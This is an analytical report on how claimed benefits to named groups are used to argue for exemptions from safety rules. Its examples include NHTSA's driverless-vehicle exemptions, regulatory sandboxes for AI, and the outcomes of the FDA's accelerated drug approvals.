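# When claimed social benefits are used to justify relaxing AI safety requirements

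## Safety rules, exemptions and where benefits enter the decision

Governments set safety rules for products that can injure people, and companies often ask for relief from those rules, sometimes arguing that it would help people who deserve help. A driverless taxi company may point to blind people, who cannot drive. A company whose software prescribes medicine may point to patients who live far from a doctor, and a lender that scores applicants with a statistical model may point to borrowers whom banks have turned away. These products all rely on artificial intelligence (AI), but the argument is older. People with AIDS made it to American drug regulators in the 1980s, when many of them expected to die before the usual trials finished.

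The *claimed benefit* is the good that a company or its supporters say the relief will bring, and the *named beneficiaries* are the people they say will gain. Neither term implies bad faith. Many claimed benefits are real, and a rule that keeps a useful product off the market can also hurt people. These claims are hard to judge because the company usually gains from the relief whether or not the benefit arrives, and the named beneficiaries rarely apply for the relief themselves.

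### What a safety requirement does

A *safety requirement* is a rule, intended to prevent harm, that a product or its maker must satisfy before or during use. It may concern equipment (a car must have mirrors), performance (a backup camera must show a certain area behind the car), evidence (a drug company must run trials) or conduct (an operator must report crashes).

In most fields the maker has to show early on that a product is safe, because the maker designed it and can test it. A car buyer cannot tell in a showroom how often the brakes fail, and a pedestrian hit by the car never chose to buy it. Money cannot repair every injury. If a regulator had to prove a product dangerous before acting, much of its evidence would be injuries the product had already caused.

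Safety rules vary in how much a maker must prove and to whom. An American drug company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed its trials and approved it. Cars need no such approval. The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions on manufacturing, selling, and importing noncomplying motor vehicles and equipment* bars anyone from making for sale or selling a vehicle that falls short of the federal standards, but the carmaker itself certifies that its vehicles comply. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes the standards, can test vehicles later and act against defects.

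Where no standard exists, the only federal restriction on a vehicle's performance is that it must not have a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020), a decision about a small delivery robot, states that no federal standard regulates how well an automated system drives. There was still no such standard in July 2026, when NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to help produce the first ones. Federal standards therefore cover a driverless taxi's windshield glass, but how well it drives is a matter for defect law, state rules and any terms a regulator attaches.

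### Which rules count as AI safety requirements

Many rules apply to an AI system because of the job it does, even though they were not written with AI in mind. Vehicle standards apply to a car whether a person or a computer steers it. The FDA regulates software as a medical device if it diagnoses or treats disease. American lenders must give a rejected applicant specific reasons, even if a model made the decision, and may not discriminate by race or sex. This report includes the lending rules, which some would call consumer protection rather than safety rules, because their purpose is to prevent harm and because firms also cite social benefits when they seek relief from them.

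Other rules apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, whose dangers, such as helping someone build a weapon or escaping their operators' control, are not tied to any one product. A California law enacted in September 2025 requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. Claimed benefits are harder to weigh against rules like these. A windshield standard protects people in and around the car, some of whom also benefit from the ride, but when millions of people use a model that one stranger might misuse, those who benefit may have little to do with those who bear the risk.

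### How governments relax a rule

An *exemption* is permission to depart from a safety requirement that stays in force for everyone else. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the US trucking regulator, normally requires interstate truck drivers to hear a forced whisper from five feet away or pass an equivalent test. In March 2026, it renewed exemptions for twelve drivers who do not meet that standard (FMCSA, 2026). Each exemption lasts two years, and each driver must report any crash within seven days and may not carry bus passengers across state lines. This case is unusually simple because the applicants themselves benefit and FMCSA could check each one's driving record before deciding.

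Regulators can also accept a product on early evidence. Under *accelerated approval*, the FDA may let a company sell a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, on condition that the company later proves in trials that patients benefit. Patients take the drug in the meantime, with no cap on how many.

A *regulatory sandbox* is a programme that lets a firm operate under relaxed rules for a limited time, under supervision. Utah has used sandbox agreements to let companies' AI prescribe certain drugs. Sandboxes appeal to regulators, who can observe the product in use on a small scale before deciding whether to change the rule.

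Governments sometimes keep a rule but delay when it takes effect. In 2024 Colorado passed a law on AI that helps decide who gets a loan, a job or a home, and in August 2025 its legislature moved the start date from February to June 2026. An agency can do much the same without legislation by announcing that it will not enforce a rule. This kind of relief covers every firm at once, and no firm has to apply for it or provide evidence.

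*Preemption* means that a higher level of government overrides the rules of a lower one. An exemption can include it. While the twelve truck drivers hold theirs, no state may enforce a conflicting law against them. Preemption can also be far broader. Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, from the summer of 2026, describes a House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, that would override state and local bans on driverless passenger cars. Manufacturers would make their own documented case that their vehicles are safe, instead of meeting a standard written by federal officials. The Eno Center thought the bill unlikely to pass in the current session. Whether preemption weakens protection depends on what replaces the overridden rules, and there is not yet a federal standard for driving software.

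### When the law requires a finding about benefits

The American statute on vehicle exemptions is the clearest example of a law that makes benefits part of the official decision. Congress first added the exemption power in 1968, and its current form is *General exemptions* (49 U.S.C. § 30113). NHTSA, acting for the Secretary of Transportation, may temporarily exempt vehicles after making two findings. The first is the *public-interest finding*, a formal conclusion that the exemption is consistent with the public interest and with the vehicle safety law. The second is that the application meets at least one of four more specific tests, which NHTSA calls bases.

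| Basis | What NHTSA must find | Limit on size | Longest term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic hardship | Compliance would cause the maker substantial hardship, and it has tried in good faith to comply | Only makers that built 10,000 vehicles or fewer in their latest production year | 3 years |
| New safety feature | The exemption would ease the development or field testing of a feature at least as safe as the standard | 2,500 vehicles sold in the US in any 12 months | 2 years |
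| Low-emission vehicle | The exemption would ease the development or field testing of such a vehicle without unreasonably lowering its safety | 2,500 in any 12 months | 2 years |
| Equal overall safety | The standard would keep the maker from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complies | 2,500 in any 12 months | 2 years |

The maker may reapply when the term ends. NHTSA must publish each application, invite comments and publish its reasons if it grants the exemption. Every exempt vehicle must carry a permanent label identifying the standards it does not meet.

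Under this design, a claimed benefit is necessary but never enough. A company could show that its vehicle would greatly improve the lives of a million people and still be denied an exemption, because the public-interest finding does not replace the required basis for one. In July, NHTSA (2026) exempted Zoox, a maker of driverless taxis, on the basis of equal overall safety. Trucking law separates benefits from safety even more strictly. FMCSA must decide whether an exemption would likely achieve the same level of safety as the rule, and that test does not include the exemption's benefits to the driver.

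The low-emission basis for an exemption does not fully separate safety from benefits. It allows some loss of safety, as long as the loss is not unreasonable, and in a footnote to the Nuro decision NHTSA wrote that a technology's novelty and its potential to cut emissions may bear on what is reasonable. The agency added that established technology, such as the ordinary battery-electric drive, could justify little or no loss. A large enough benefit can therefore, in principle, justify a somewhat less safe vehicle. The benefit also doesn't need to be connected to the rule. Nuro wanted relief from requirements for mirrors, windshield glass and the backup camera, which have nothing to do with an electric motor. Two commenters objected to that mismatch, including a road-safety group that also opposed any drop in safety, but NHTSA replied that the statute does not require a link. The agency did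 not have to decide how much loss of safety cleaner air could justify, because it found that Nuro's vehicle was no less safe.

### How NHTSA weighed Nuro's claims

Nuro's R2X was an electric grocery-delivery robot with a top speed of 25 miles an hour and no seats, steering wheel or driver. Federal regulations require a company seeking an exemption to explain why it would serve the public, and Nuro's petition had a section headed "Statement of Public Interest". Nuro argued, among other things, that field tests would eventually lead to environmental gains and higher productivity. NHTSA then asked the public 39 questions, allowed 60 days for answers instead of the usual 30, and received 24 comments. They came from trade associations, safety groups, the mayor and police chief of Scottsdale, Arizona, and the grocery chain Kroger, which had already worked with Nuro there.

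NHTSA then had wide discretion. It interprets the public interest to include the safety of the transport system as a whole, technological innovation, economic effects such as consumer benefits, and the environment. In the summary of its decision, the agency concluded that the exemption would advance the technologies in the R2X, especially its driving software, which "could lead to safety, environmental, and economic benefits" where the robots operate and perhaps later elsewhere. It gave no estimate of the size of those benefits in the summary.

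NHTSA assessed safety much more narrowly. It compared the R2X with a hypothetical version that had the mirrors, the glass and the standard camera behaviour, and asked whether leaving those parts out made the vehicle less safe. It found that it did not, because there was nobody inside to protect or distract, and that outside mirrors might even strike pedestrians. Critics had complained that the petition contained too little about how well the software drove, but both versions would use the same software, so driving skill did not affect the comparison. This is a reasonable reading of the statute, and Nuro already had a compliant robot, the R1, on the road in Arizona. However, a finding of equal safety under this test is not evidence that a vehicle drives well.

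The benefits of Nuro's exemption should also be measured against a version of the vehicle that complies with the rules, but the summary does not make that comparison. If Nuro could legally deploy a driverless delivery robot with mirrors, then much of the innovation that NHTSA credited to the exemption was available without it. The exemption itself allowed a cheaper, lighter vehicle with more room for cargo and a rear camera that never switched off. NHTSA cited these real advantages when it found that the exemption would make field testing easier, but they are much smaller than the benefits of introducing automated delivery.

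NHTSA did attach conditions. Nuro had to report on its vehicles throughout their useful life, and breaking the conditions could end the exemption. NHTSA's more recent *Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* confirms that the agency may use such conditions to ensure that an exemption is in the public interest. A regulator could in principle use them to hold a company to the benefit it promised as well as to safe operation.

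The next section of the U.S. Code, 30114, lets the Secretary exempt vehicles for research, demonstrations, training, racing or display without a public-interest finding or a 2,500-vehicle limit.

### When benefits are only a political argument

Outside procedures like these, people make claims about benefits to legislators and reporters. Washington, DC, does not allow driverless cars to operate without a human driver, and in July 2026 a committee of its council held a hearing on a bill by Councilmember Charles Allen to create permits for them. The Eno Center for Transportation reports that disabled residents were divided. Some said the cars would improve their lives because human ride-hailing drivers refuse passengers with guide dogs. Others warned that without explicit wording on access for people with a range of disabilities, the new vehicles would have the same failings as ride-hailing.

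Council members don't have to make findings about any of this or publish their reasons, and each can give the testimony whatever weight seems right. Once the bill passes, the promise binds a company only if the council has written it into the text, as the doubtful witnesses asked. Rules for developers of the most capable AI models mostly work this way too. California's 2025 law has no counterpart to section 30113, so a developer who thinks the law will delay a cure for a disease takes that argument to lawmakers and the public.

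Regulators also make political arguments. In its July announcement, NHTSA wrote of the technology's "immense potential" to make roads safer and blamed a patchwork of rules for stifling innovation. It also listed the vehicle standards it is rewriting, including those for braking and mirrors, and noted that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once the work is complete. There is a good case for rewriting the standards, since a brake pedal is useless in a car that nobody drives and it makes little sense to exempt manufacturers one at a time. But the public-interest finding, the limit of 2,500 vehicles and the power to attach terms apply only to exemptions. Rewriting a standard involves its own round of public comment, but it doesn't require any single company to explain whom its vehicles will help.

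## The argument for relaxing a rule, premise by premise

When a company does explain whom its product will help, it often uses only one sentence. That sentence contains five separate claims, and a regulator who grants the exemption for that reason has accepted all of them.

Suppose a company wants an exemption for a driverless car that lacks some required equipment. It says that blind people in a rural county will be able to travel without asking anyone for a lift. At full strength, the argument runs like this:

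1. The benefit is real. The car works, and a blind person can make trips in it.
2. The benefit will reach the named beneficiaries. The company will serve that county, at a price blind residents can pay, through an app they can operate.
3. The safety requirement is what keeps the benefit from them. Without the exemption they would go without, or wait much longer.
4. The benefit is worth the added risk to everyone exposed, including pedestrians who will never ride in the car.
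5. Officials can check whether the promise came true, and can withdraw the exemption if it did not.

If all five premises are true, a regulator who refuses the exemption is hurting blind residents to spare other people a smaller harm. The argument is no weaker when companies make it, so anyone who opposes the exemption has to say which premise is false.

Premises often fail because they overstate the size of the benefit. *Selling AI*, a 2019 essay on driverless cars in Issues in Science and Technology, collected statements by carmakers and their supporters about the lives the cars would save. In 2018 the chief executive of Waymo, Google's driverless car company, predicted that the technology would cut deaths worldwide by 1.25 million a year. About that many people died on the roads each year, so his figure assumed that driverless cars would prevent nearly all road deaths. To do that, the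 cars would have to work as well on unmarked Indian roads as they do where engineers test them.

The essay also disputed the third premise. Promoters presented the cars as the only answer to road deaths, when seat belts, roundabouts and drunk-driving laws had been reducing them for decades. Minnesota redesigned its roads to make drivers' mistakes less often fatal, and its road deaths fell by 40 percent in ten years, though the fall may have had several causes. If people can get much of a benefit with the rule in place, the rule isn't withholding that part.

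### Why regulators may undercount benefits

Officials who decide these cases face lopsided pressure. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an article from an American free-market foundation, illustrates this with drug approval. If the FDA approves a harmful drug, reporters can find the victims and write about them. If it rejects a good one, people die of diseases they already had, and the article calls these less noticeable deaths an "invisible graveyard". The *cost of delay* is the harm people suffer because a useful product arrives later than it could have.

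*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* adds that only one of these errors corrects itself. People notice the injuries from a bad drug and the agency can act, but nobody takes a rejected drug, so nobody learns what it would have done. According to the Cato Institute (2016), companies mostly don't complain because they are reluctant to antagonise the FDA or alarm investors, and they usually hand over whatever further data the agency asks for. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* says that when the FDA announces an important approval, almost nobody asks how many people died waiting for the drug during its review, which generally took two or three years at the time.

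These publishers want lighter drug regulation, but the asymmetry they describe doesn't depend on their views. It also applies beyond drugs. The Cato article is about gatekeepers, officials who must approve a product before anyone can sell it. In the United States, carmakers certify ordinary cars themselves, so a timid official cannot delay them. But an unusual car that needs an exemption must wait for the regulator's approval, which makes the regulator a gatekeeper too.

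Concluding that regulators are too cautious overall is a further step, and the evidence for it has gaps. The Cato article's example of a regrettable delay is the FDA's refusal to approve eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. But the refusal was a mistake only if the drug works, and the agency and the drug's supporters disagreed about whether it does. The question about yesterday's deaths covers only drugs that passed review. A fair count would also include people who are alive because a review stopped a dangerous drug. They are just as hard to identify, since none of them knows they would have taken it.

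Harm from an approved drug can be invisible as well. A cancer patient who takes a useless drug dies about when the cancer would have killed her without it, and nobody can point to the better treatment she might have had. Mistaken approvals are corrected only when the injury is unusual enough for someone to trace it. Economists have tried to quantify the balance between the two kinds of error with formal models.

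Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, makes a similar case about AI in *The Law of AI for Good*, published in the *Florida Law Review* in 2023. She examined American and European proposals for regulating AI and found that they dealt almost exclusively with its risks. She lists six fallacies behind this, and most of them involve failing to compare AI with the alternative. Critics expect a machine to be perfect when the alternative is a fallible person. They might reject a driverless car because it crashes at all, without asking whether it crashes less often than human drivers do.

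Lobel argues that critics also forget scarcity. Headlines report that a screening program reads X-rays slightly worse than two highly trained radiologists working together, but most patients will never have two such radiologists. She also argues that people give more weight to the risk of using a tool than to the risk of not using it, which she connects with loss aversion, the well-documented tendency to feel a loss more than an equal gain. The draft of the European Union's AI Act that she examined covered the dangers of using AI but not the dangers of failing to use it where it outperforms existing systems.

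She thinks that once an automated system has proved better, people should sometimes have a right to its decision, and the law should sometimes forbid a human to step in. She imagines the FDA or the aviation regulator requiring automation when it proves safer for patients or travellers.

Lobel is right that a regulator should compare a product with what people actually have, and assessing the fourth premise requires that comparison. Her article doesn't establish the first premise for any particular product. She calls the risks real and significant, and says she is not evaluating the systems she describes, such as Microsoft's Seeing AI, which describes a blind person's surroundings aloud. She asks policymakers to evaluate them.

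Her point about scarcity also makes the second premise more important. An X-ray program is worth most in a town with no radiologist, but its maker may find it easier to sell to hospitals that have several. Most of her proposals would give governments more to do, including testing programmes, technical standards and regulatory sandboxes. A duty to automate would add a requirement rather than grant an exemption. Her picture of policy is somewhat dated now that NHTSA itself promotes driverless cars.

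Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, is suspicious of early rules. From the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT, he sees breakthroughs provoking wonder, then fear, then legislation that protects established firms and suppresses experiments. If he is right, the losses include the benefits of products nobody got to try, which are the hardest to count. But that supports fewer or better rules for everybody, rather than an exemption for one company. An exemption goes to the company that has the lawyers to apply for it, and may entrench that company if the rule still binds its rivals.

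### How the premises multiply

Each of the first three premises can reduce a claimed benefit, and the reductions compound. In an invented example, a company claims its product will do 1,000 units of good, where a unit is whatever the parties care about, such as a year of healthy life.

| Step (all numbers invented) | Fraction that survives | Units left |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit the company claims | | 1,000 |
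| Chance that the benefit is real | 0.5 | 500 |
| Share that reaches the named beneficiaries | 0.4 | 200 |
| Share of that which depends on the exemption | 0.3 | 60 |

The regulator should therefore weigh 60 units, or 6 percent of the claimed benefit, against the added risk. Even if these fractions are too harsh, a claim whose parts are all likely can still shrink by nearly half. With 0.8 at every step, which most people would read as "probably true", 512 of the 1,000 units are left.

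Sixty units of benefit may be enough to justify an exemption, depending on the risk it adds. Where a regulator finds no added risk, as NHTSA did with Nuro's delivery robot, almost any benefit is enough. But if the exemption would cause 100 units of injury, 60 units of benefit is too little, even though 1,000 would have looked like far more than enough.

The last fraction depends on the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the exemption. British officials who fund housing have used this idea for years, calling it additionality. In one example from the Homes and Communities Agency's *Additionality Guide* (2014), since withdrawn as out of date, a scheme refurbishes 100 empty homes. Twenty go to people outside the target group. Half of the remaining 80 replace houses that a local builder now decides not to build, which leaves 40. Ten of the original 100 would have been refurbished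 anyway. Two of those ten are assumed to go to people outside the target group, so only eight more are subtracted, and the scheme has added 32 homes.

The counterfactual can also make a benefit larger than it looks. In another of the agency's examples, jobs in an area rise from 8,000 to 20,000, but they would have reached 15,000 anyway, so the scheme added only 5,000. If the area had been on course to shrink to 5,000 jobs, the same scheme would have added 15,000, more than the visible rise of 12,000. A driverless service in a county about to lose its only bus could be worth more than a survey of today's travel would suggest.

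The agency called the multiplication the simplest form of the calculation and warned that it doesn't always fit. For instance, the multiplication assumes that the share of the benefit going to outsiders is the same throughout. The same caution applies to exemptions, because patients with no other treatment may both gain the most from a new drug and depend the most on early access to it. In that case, using average fractions understates how much the exemption helps them.

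In practice, a benefit often shrinks at routine administrative steps. *System effectiveness of a targeted free mass distribution* followed a programme that gave out free mosquito nets in Zanzibar. Of 50 sampled in one district from the least poor fifth of the population, 48 registered for a net, all 48 came to the distribution point, 43 received one, and in 32 cases a child was sleeping under it. That is 64 percent of the sample, even though no single step looks disastrous.

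The figure was 44 percent among the poorest fifth. The largest gap opened at registration, where 70 percent of the poorest signed up, compared with 96 percent of the least poor. The poorest families who got a net were more likely to use it. The samples were small enough for chance to explain the gap in the final figures, and in a second district rich and poor did equally well. Still, many of the people who needed the free nets, and for whom they were intended, ended up without one. Researchers elsewhere in public health use the same arithmetic. *The impact of pastoralist mobility on tuberculosis control in Ethiopia*, a review of published studies, treats a service's effect in a community as the product of factors such as whether people can reach it, afford it and keep to the treatment.

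A regulator rarely knows the fractions in advance, but it can look at how earlier promises turned out. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for judging proposals, requires officials to correct for optimism at the outset by raising the estimated costs and lowering the estimated benefits. Officials should base the size of the correction on past forecasting errors. An agency that grants exemptions could make similar corrections using its own files if it had recorded what earlier applicants delivered.

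The case for keeping a rule should face similar discounts, because it also depends on whether the danger is real, whether the rule reduces it, and whether another law would reduce it anyway. A regulator who cuts the company's claimed benefit from 1,000 units to 60 but accepts the rule's claimed protection at face value makes the mistake Lobel complains of.

The fifth premise supports the argument by limiting the harm if the exemption proves to be a mistake. In this example, the expected benefit of 60 units is the average of two equally likely outcomes, 120 units and none. Suppose any benefit would arrive evenly over ten years, and the exemption causes 10 units of harm each year. If the exemption stays in place for all ten years, it does 100 units of harm for an expected benefit of 60, an expected net loss of 40.

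Now suppose the regulator can find out after one year whether the benefit is real, and ends the exemption if it isn't. If the benefit is real, the exemption runs its full term and yields 120 minus 100, a gain of 20. If it isn't, the public suffers one year's harm, a loss of 10. The average is a gain of 5. An exemption that would be a bad bet if permanent therefore becomes a slightly good one when the regulator can revoke it, which is much of the case for sandboxes. The gain disappears if the evidence takes five years to arrive, or if by then the product has so many customers that nobody dares to withdraw it.

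### Arguments that resemble this one

Several other arguments for allowing a product use similar words but need different evidence. The closest is a cost-benefit analysis that counts everyone. HM Treasury tells officials to count a proposal's effects on all of British society, not only its target population, and to compare each option with business as usual. In the invented example, 300 of the 500 real units went to people outside the named group. If three-tenths of those 300 also depend on the exemption, the exemption produces another 90 units, for a total of 150.

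A regulator could reasonably grant the exemption for a gain of 150 units when 60 would not be enough. But the reason would then be that the product is useful to the public, with the named beneficiaries receiving two-fifths of the gain. Companies mention disabled or poor people because many of us think a gain matters more when it goes to someone who has less. That view is defensible, and the Treasury asks officials to show how costs and benefits fall on different groups. However, it adds weight only to the 60 units that go to the named beneficiaries, and not to the 90 that go to everybody else.

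A legal right to equal access doesn't depend on adding up benefits and harms. If the law entitles a blind man to take a taxi with his guide dog, the driver may not refuse on the ground that other passengers would be happier. The right also places a duty on the company that he can enforce. An exemption justified by his needs gives the company a permission instead. If the company then decides that his county is unprofitable, he can't enforce its promise of service unless the regulator wrote it into the terms. Lobel's discussion of disability is partly about such rights. She argues that American law should expect more accommodation of disabled people as technology makes it cheaper.

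A dying patient who takes an unapproved drug bears most of the risk herself, and if her doctor has been frank with her, her consent provides much of the support for the fourth premise, whereas a pedestrian hasn't consented to the risk from the driverless car beside him. The patient's choice doesn't justify selling the drug to the general public, because the thousands who later buy it may assume that someone has already shown that it works.

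### Why a motive does not settle the question

A pretext is a reason someone offers in place of their real one. A company may want an exemption for the revenue but cite blind riders because they make a sympathetic case. Its claim about blind riders would be a pretext but could still be true, since whether they can travel alone in the car depends on the car, the service and the riders. Similarly, insulin works even though drug companies sell it to make money. A sincere claim can also be false, as when a mother believes an experimental drug is helping her son but it is doing nothing.

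*Selling AI* explicitly does not contest the potential safety of driverless cars. It objects that promoters used safety to crowd out discussion of other ways to prevent deaths, and of whether disabled and elderly people would be willing and able to use the cars. One can accept this criticism and still think the cars should be on the road.

Motive does affect how much to trust the evidence. A company that gains from an exemption chooses which tests to run and which results to publish, and it may also fund the groups that speak for the beneficiaries. Motive also helps predict what the company will do once it has the exemption and the rural route is losing money. The sensible response is to ask for better evidence and enforceable terms. The same goes for opponents, who may also have interests at stake, such as taxi drivers who would lose fares or an established lender that would face a new rival.

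To show that a claimed benefit is a pretext, a regulator has to find out what people were thinking, which is difficult and seldom necessary. If the claim is false, checking the five premises will reveal that, and there is little reason to block a useful product because its maker had the wrong motives.

### Two test cases

Suppose two companies apply to exempt identical vehicles, which they will run in the same towns with the same fares and the same app. One application has a moving section about blind riders, and the other doesn't mention them. The regulator should treat the two alike, because the applications differ only in their writing, and blind residents of those towns will gain as much from either company.

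One reply is that the section might tell officials something they didn't know, such as that blind people in those towns have no other transport. But that fact, once known, supports both applications. Another is that the section might show that the company cares about blind riders and will look after them when problems arise. The section is some evidence of this, but it is easy to fake, and a regulator who values such care can ask for a commitment, such as an app that works with a screen reader and a minimum number of years in each town. If only one company accepts those terms, the applications are no longer identical, and the regulator has a good reason to prefer that company's. Officials should still count the blind riders who would benefit from the application that doesn't mention them, as Lobel's argument about neglected benefits would require.

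In the second case, an exemption gives a large gain to 100 people and adds a tiny risk for a million others who gain nothing. Suppose each of the 100 gains a year of healthy life, and each of the million takes on an extra one-in-a-million chance of dying. On average, one of the million will die and lose, say, 40 years, so the exemption produces a net gain of 60 years. If the risk is instead one in 100,000, an average of ten people will die and lose a total of 400 years, so the exemption produces a net loss of 300 years.

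Most people would consider both risks tiny, and no ordinary trial could tell them apart. To be 95 percent confident that a risk of death is below one in 100,000, a company would have to expose about 300,000 people with no deaths. For one in a million, it would need about three million, three times as many as the exemption exposes. The regulator therefore has to rely on engineering analysis or experience with similar products, and a tenfold error in the resulting estimate reverses the answer.

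Even if the total were reliable, philosophers would disagree about whether relaxing the rule is fair, because they disagree about which losses to compare. One approach compares each person's prospects beforehand. Each of the 100 stands to lose a year if the regulator refuses, while each of the million stands to lose about 21 minutes on average if it agrees, so on this view the 100 have the stronger claim. Another approach compares what actually happens to each person. One woman who was never going to benefit loses 40 years, more than any of the 100 gains.

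The practical questions are easier. The company may be able to serve the 100 while exposing far fewer than a million people, by running only on certain roads or at certain hours. It can carry insurance that pays the family of anyone it kills. The regulator also has to account for the other exemptions it has granted, because a person exposed to a thousand risks of one in a million faces a total risk of about one in a thousand.

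## Is the benefit real? Drugs approved early for patients with few options

Officials usually have to judge a claimed benefit before anyone knows whether it is real, and they seldom go back to check. Accelerated drug approval is an exception because the company must later run a *confirmatory trial* to show whether the drug helps patients. Companies have run these trials for more than thirty years, so drug approval is a good place to test whether claimed benefits are real.

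### What AIDS patients asked for

Since 1962, American law has required companies to prove that a new drug is effective as well as safe. For an AIDS drug in the 1980s, that meant running a trial until enough patients had died or become gravely ill to show a difference between the treated and untreated groups. The FDA approved AZT, the first drug against HIV, in March 1987, after researchers stopped a trial early because 19 patients on placebo had died, compared with one on AZT. It did not approve a second drug until October 1991, by which time AIDS had killed more than 100,000 Americans.

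In October 1988 about a thousand protesters, led by the activist group ACT UP, surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. They had studied the agency's rules and made specific demands. They wanted people with no other treatment to get drugs sooner, and they wanted an end to trials that gave some of those people a placebo. Over the next few years activists also pressed the agency to accept blood tests as evidence that a drug worked, because someone with two years to live could not wait for a four-year trial.

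The FDA accepted much of this. It approved the 1991 drug, didanosine, largely because patients' blood tests improved, and in December 1992 it issued a general rule for serious diseases with few treatments. Congress later wrote the rule into law.

### How a blood test stands in for a longer life

HIV destroys CD4 cells, which the body needs to fight infection. When a patient has too few, infections that a healthy person would easily recover from can be fatal. A drug that raises the CD4 count should therefore postpone those infections, and a laboratory can measure the count within weeks. The count is a *surrogate measure*, a laboratory or imaging result used in place of what patients care about, such as living longer.

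Under accelerated approval, the company gives the drug to a group of patients, often a small one with nobody on placebo, and measures the surrogate. The FDA decides whether the change is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. If so, the company can start selling the drug. The confirmatory trial then measures how patients feel, how well they function or how long they live. If the results satisfy the FDA, it converts the drug to regular approval. If they don't, the company withdraws the drug or the FDA can force it to.

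It isn't enough for a surrogate to rise and fall with the disease. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026), a report from the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), which assesses the value of drugs, explains that the drug's effect on the patient must come through its effect on the surrogate. People with grey hair die sooner than people without it, but hair dye doesn't lengthen anyone's life.

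AIDS researchers soon met this problem in a British and French trial called Concorde. About 1,750 people with HIV but no symptoms took AZT either at once or only when they became ill. Starting at once kept CD4 counts, the surrogate measure, higher throughout the trial but did not benefit patients. After three years, 92 percent of those who started at once were alive, compared with 94 percent of those who waited.

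A surrogate may also miss harm. The FDA granted the cancer drug Avastin accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed the growth of tumours. Four later trials failed to confirm a benefit, and Kaltenboeck and colleagues say that deaths caused by the treatment were one reason it did not help women live longer. Voxelotor, for sickle cell disease, raised patients' haemoglobin and won accelerated approval in 2019. Its maker, Pfizer, withdrew it in 2024 after more patients died on the drug than on placebo in later trials.

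### Where early access paid off

Protease inhibitors, which block an enzyme HIV needs, began to reach American patients through accelerated approval in December 1995. In a trial that reported in 1997, adding one of them to two older drugs roughly halved the number of people who developed AIDS or died. The American death rate from HIV fell by almost half in a single year. Because the FDA didn't wait for that trial, people who would have died in 1996 survived.

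Imatinib, a pill for chronic myeloid leukaemia, had a similar history. The FDA approved it in 2001 because it cleared cancerous cells from the blood and marrow of patients whom the standard treatment had failed. In a later study of newly diagnosed patients who started on the drug, about 83 percent were alive after ten years. Before imatinib, many patients died within five or six years.

The cancer drug pembrolizumab, sold as Keytruda, received accelerated approval for advanced melanoma in 2014 and regular approval the next year. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that its maker, Merck, estimates accelerated approval brought the drug to patients about three years sooner. They also cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each. But the gains were uneven, with a few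 drugs giving some patients years and many others giving little or nothing.

*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of how uneven the gains were. The study covered 90 cancer uses that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. It estimated how many patients in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, took each drug before the FDA settled its status. It then used survival figures from clinical trials to model how much longer those patients lived than they would have on the older treatment. The calculation counts only what early access added, compared with what would have happened without it.

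About 179,000 patients got early access to these drugs and gained an estimated 76,000 years of life. Three of the 90 approvals, one for melanoma and two for the most common form of lung cancer, accounted for 68 percent of the gain. Only 45 percent of patients took a drug for a use in which trials had shown longer survival. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year gained. These figures depend on modelling. When a prescription could have been for several uses, the researchers assigned it to one with a survival benefit, which, if anything, makes early access look better.

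### What the later trials showed

A drug can be approved for several uses, which the FDA calls indications, and may succeed in some and fail in others, so researchers count uses rather than drugs. In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) went through the FDA's public records for cancer drugs. They focused on the 46 uses approved between 2013 and 2017, because companies had had more than five years to finish the confirmatory trials. They counted a benefit as real if patients in the confirmatory trial lived longer or had a better quality of life.

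In a follow-up study, Liu and others looked at products for diseases other than cancer. AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* (2025) describes the results for 50 products approved between 2013 and 2024, including 12 vaccines and 11 drugs for neurological diseases.

| | Cancer uses approved 2013–2017 | Other products approved 2013–2024 |
|---|---|---|
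| Accelerated approvals | 46 | 50 |
| Converted to regular approval | 29 | 19 |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 3 |
| Still undecided | 7 | 28 |
| Benefit that patients would notice | 20 proved longer life or better quality of life | 9 converted on a clinical outcome |

Twenty of the 46 cancer uses (43 percent) had proved a benefit, but seven had no results yet. Among the 39 with results, the share was about half. The invented example earlier assumed a claimed benefit had an even chance of being real, which is about right for cancer drugs. The record outside cancer is harder to interpret because more than half the products were still awaiting confirmation. Many of them were new, and the companies' own plans allowed a median of 4.6 years for the confirmatory trial.

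Counts over longer periods show similar results. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the FDA granted accelerated approval 278 times between 1992 and 2021, and that half of these had converted to regular approval, in a median of 3.2 years. A 2022 report by federal inspectors found that for 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials, those trials had missed their original completion dates.

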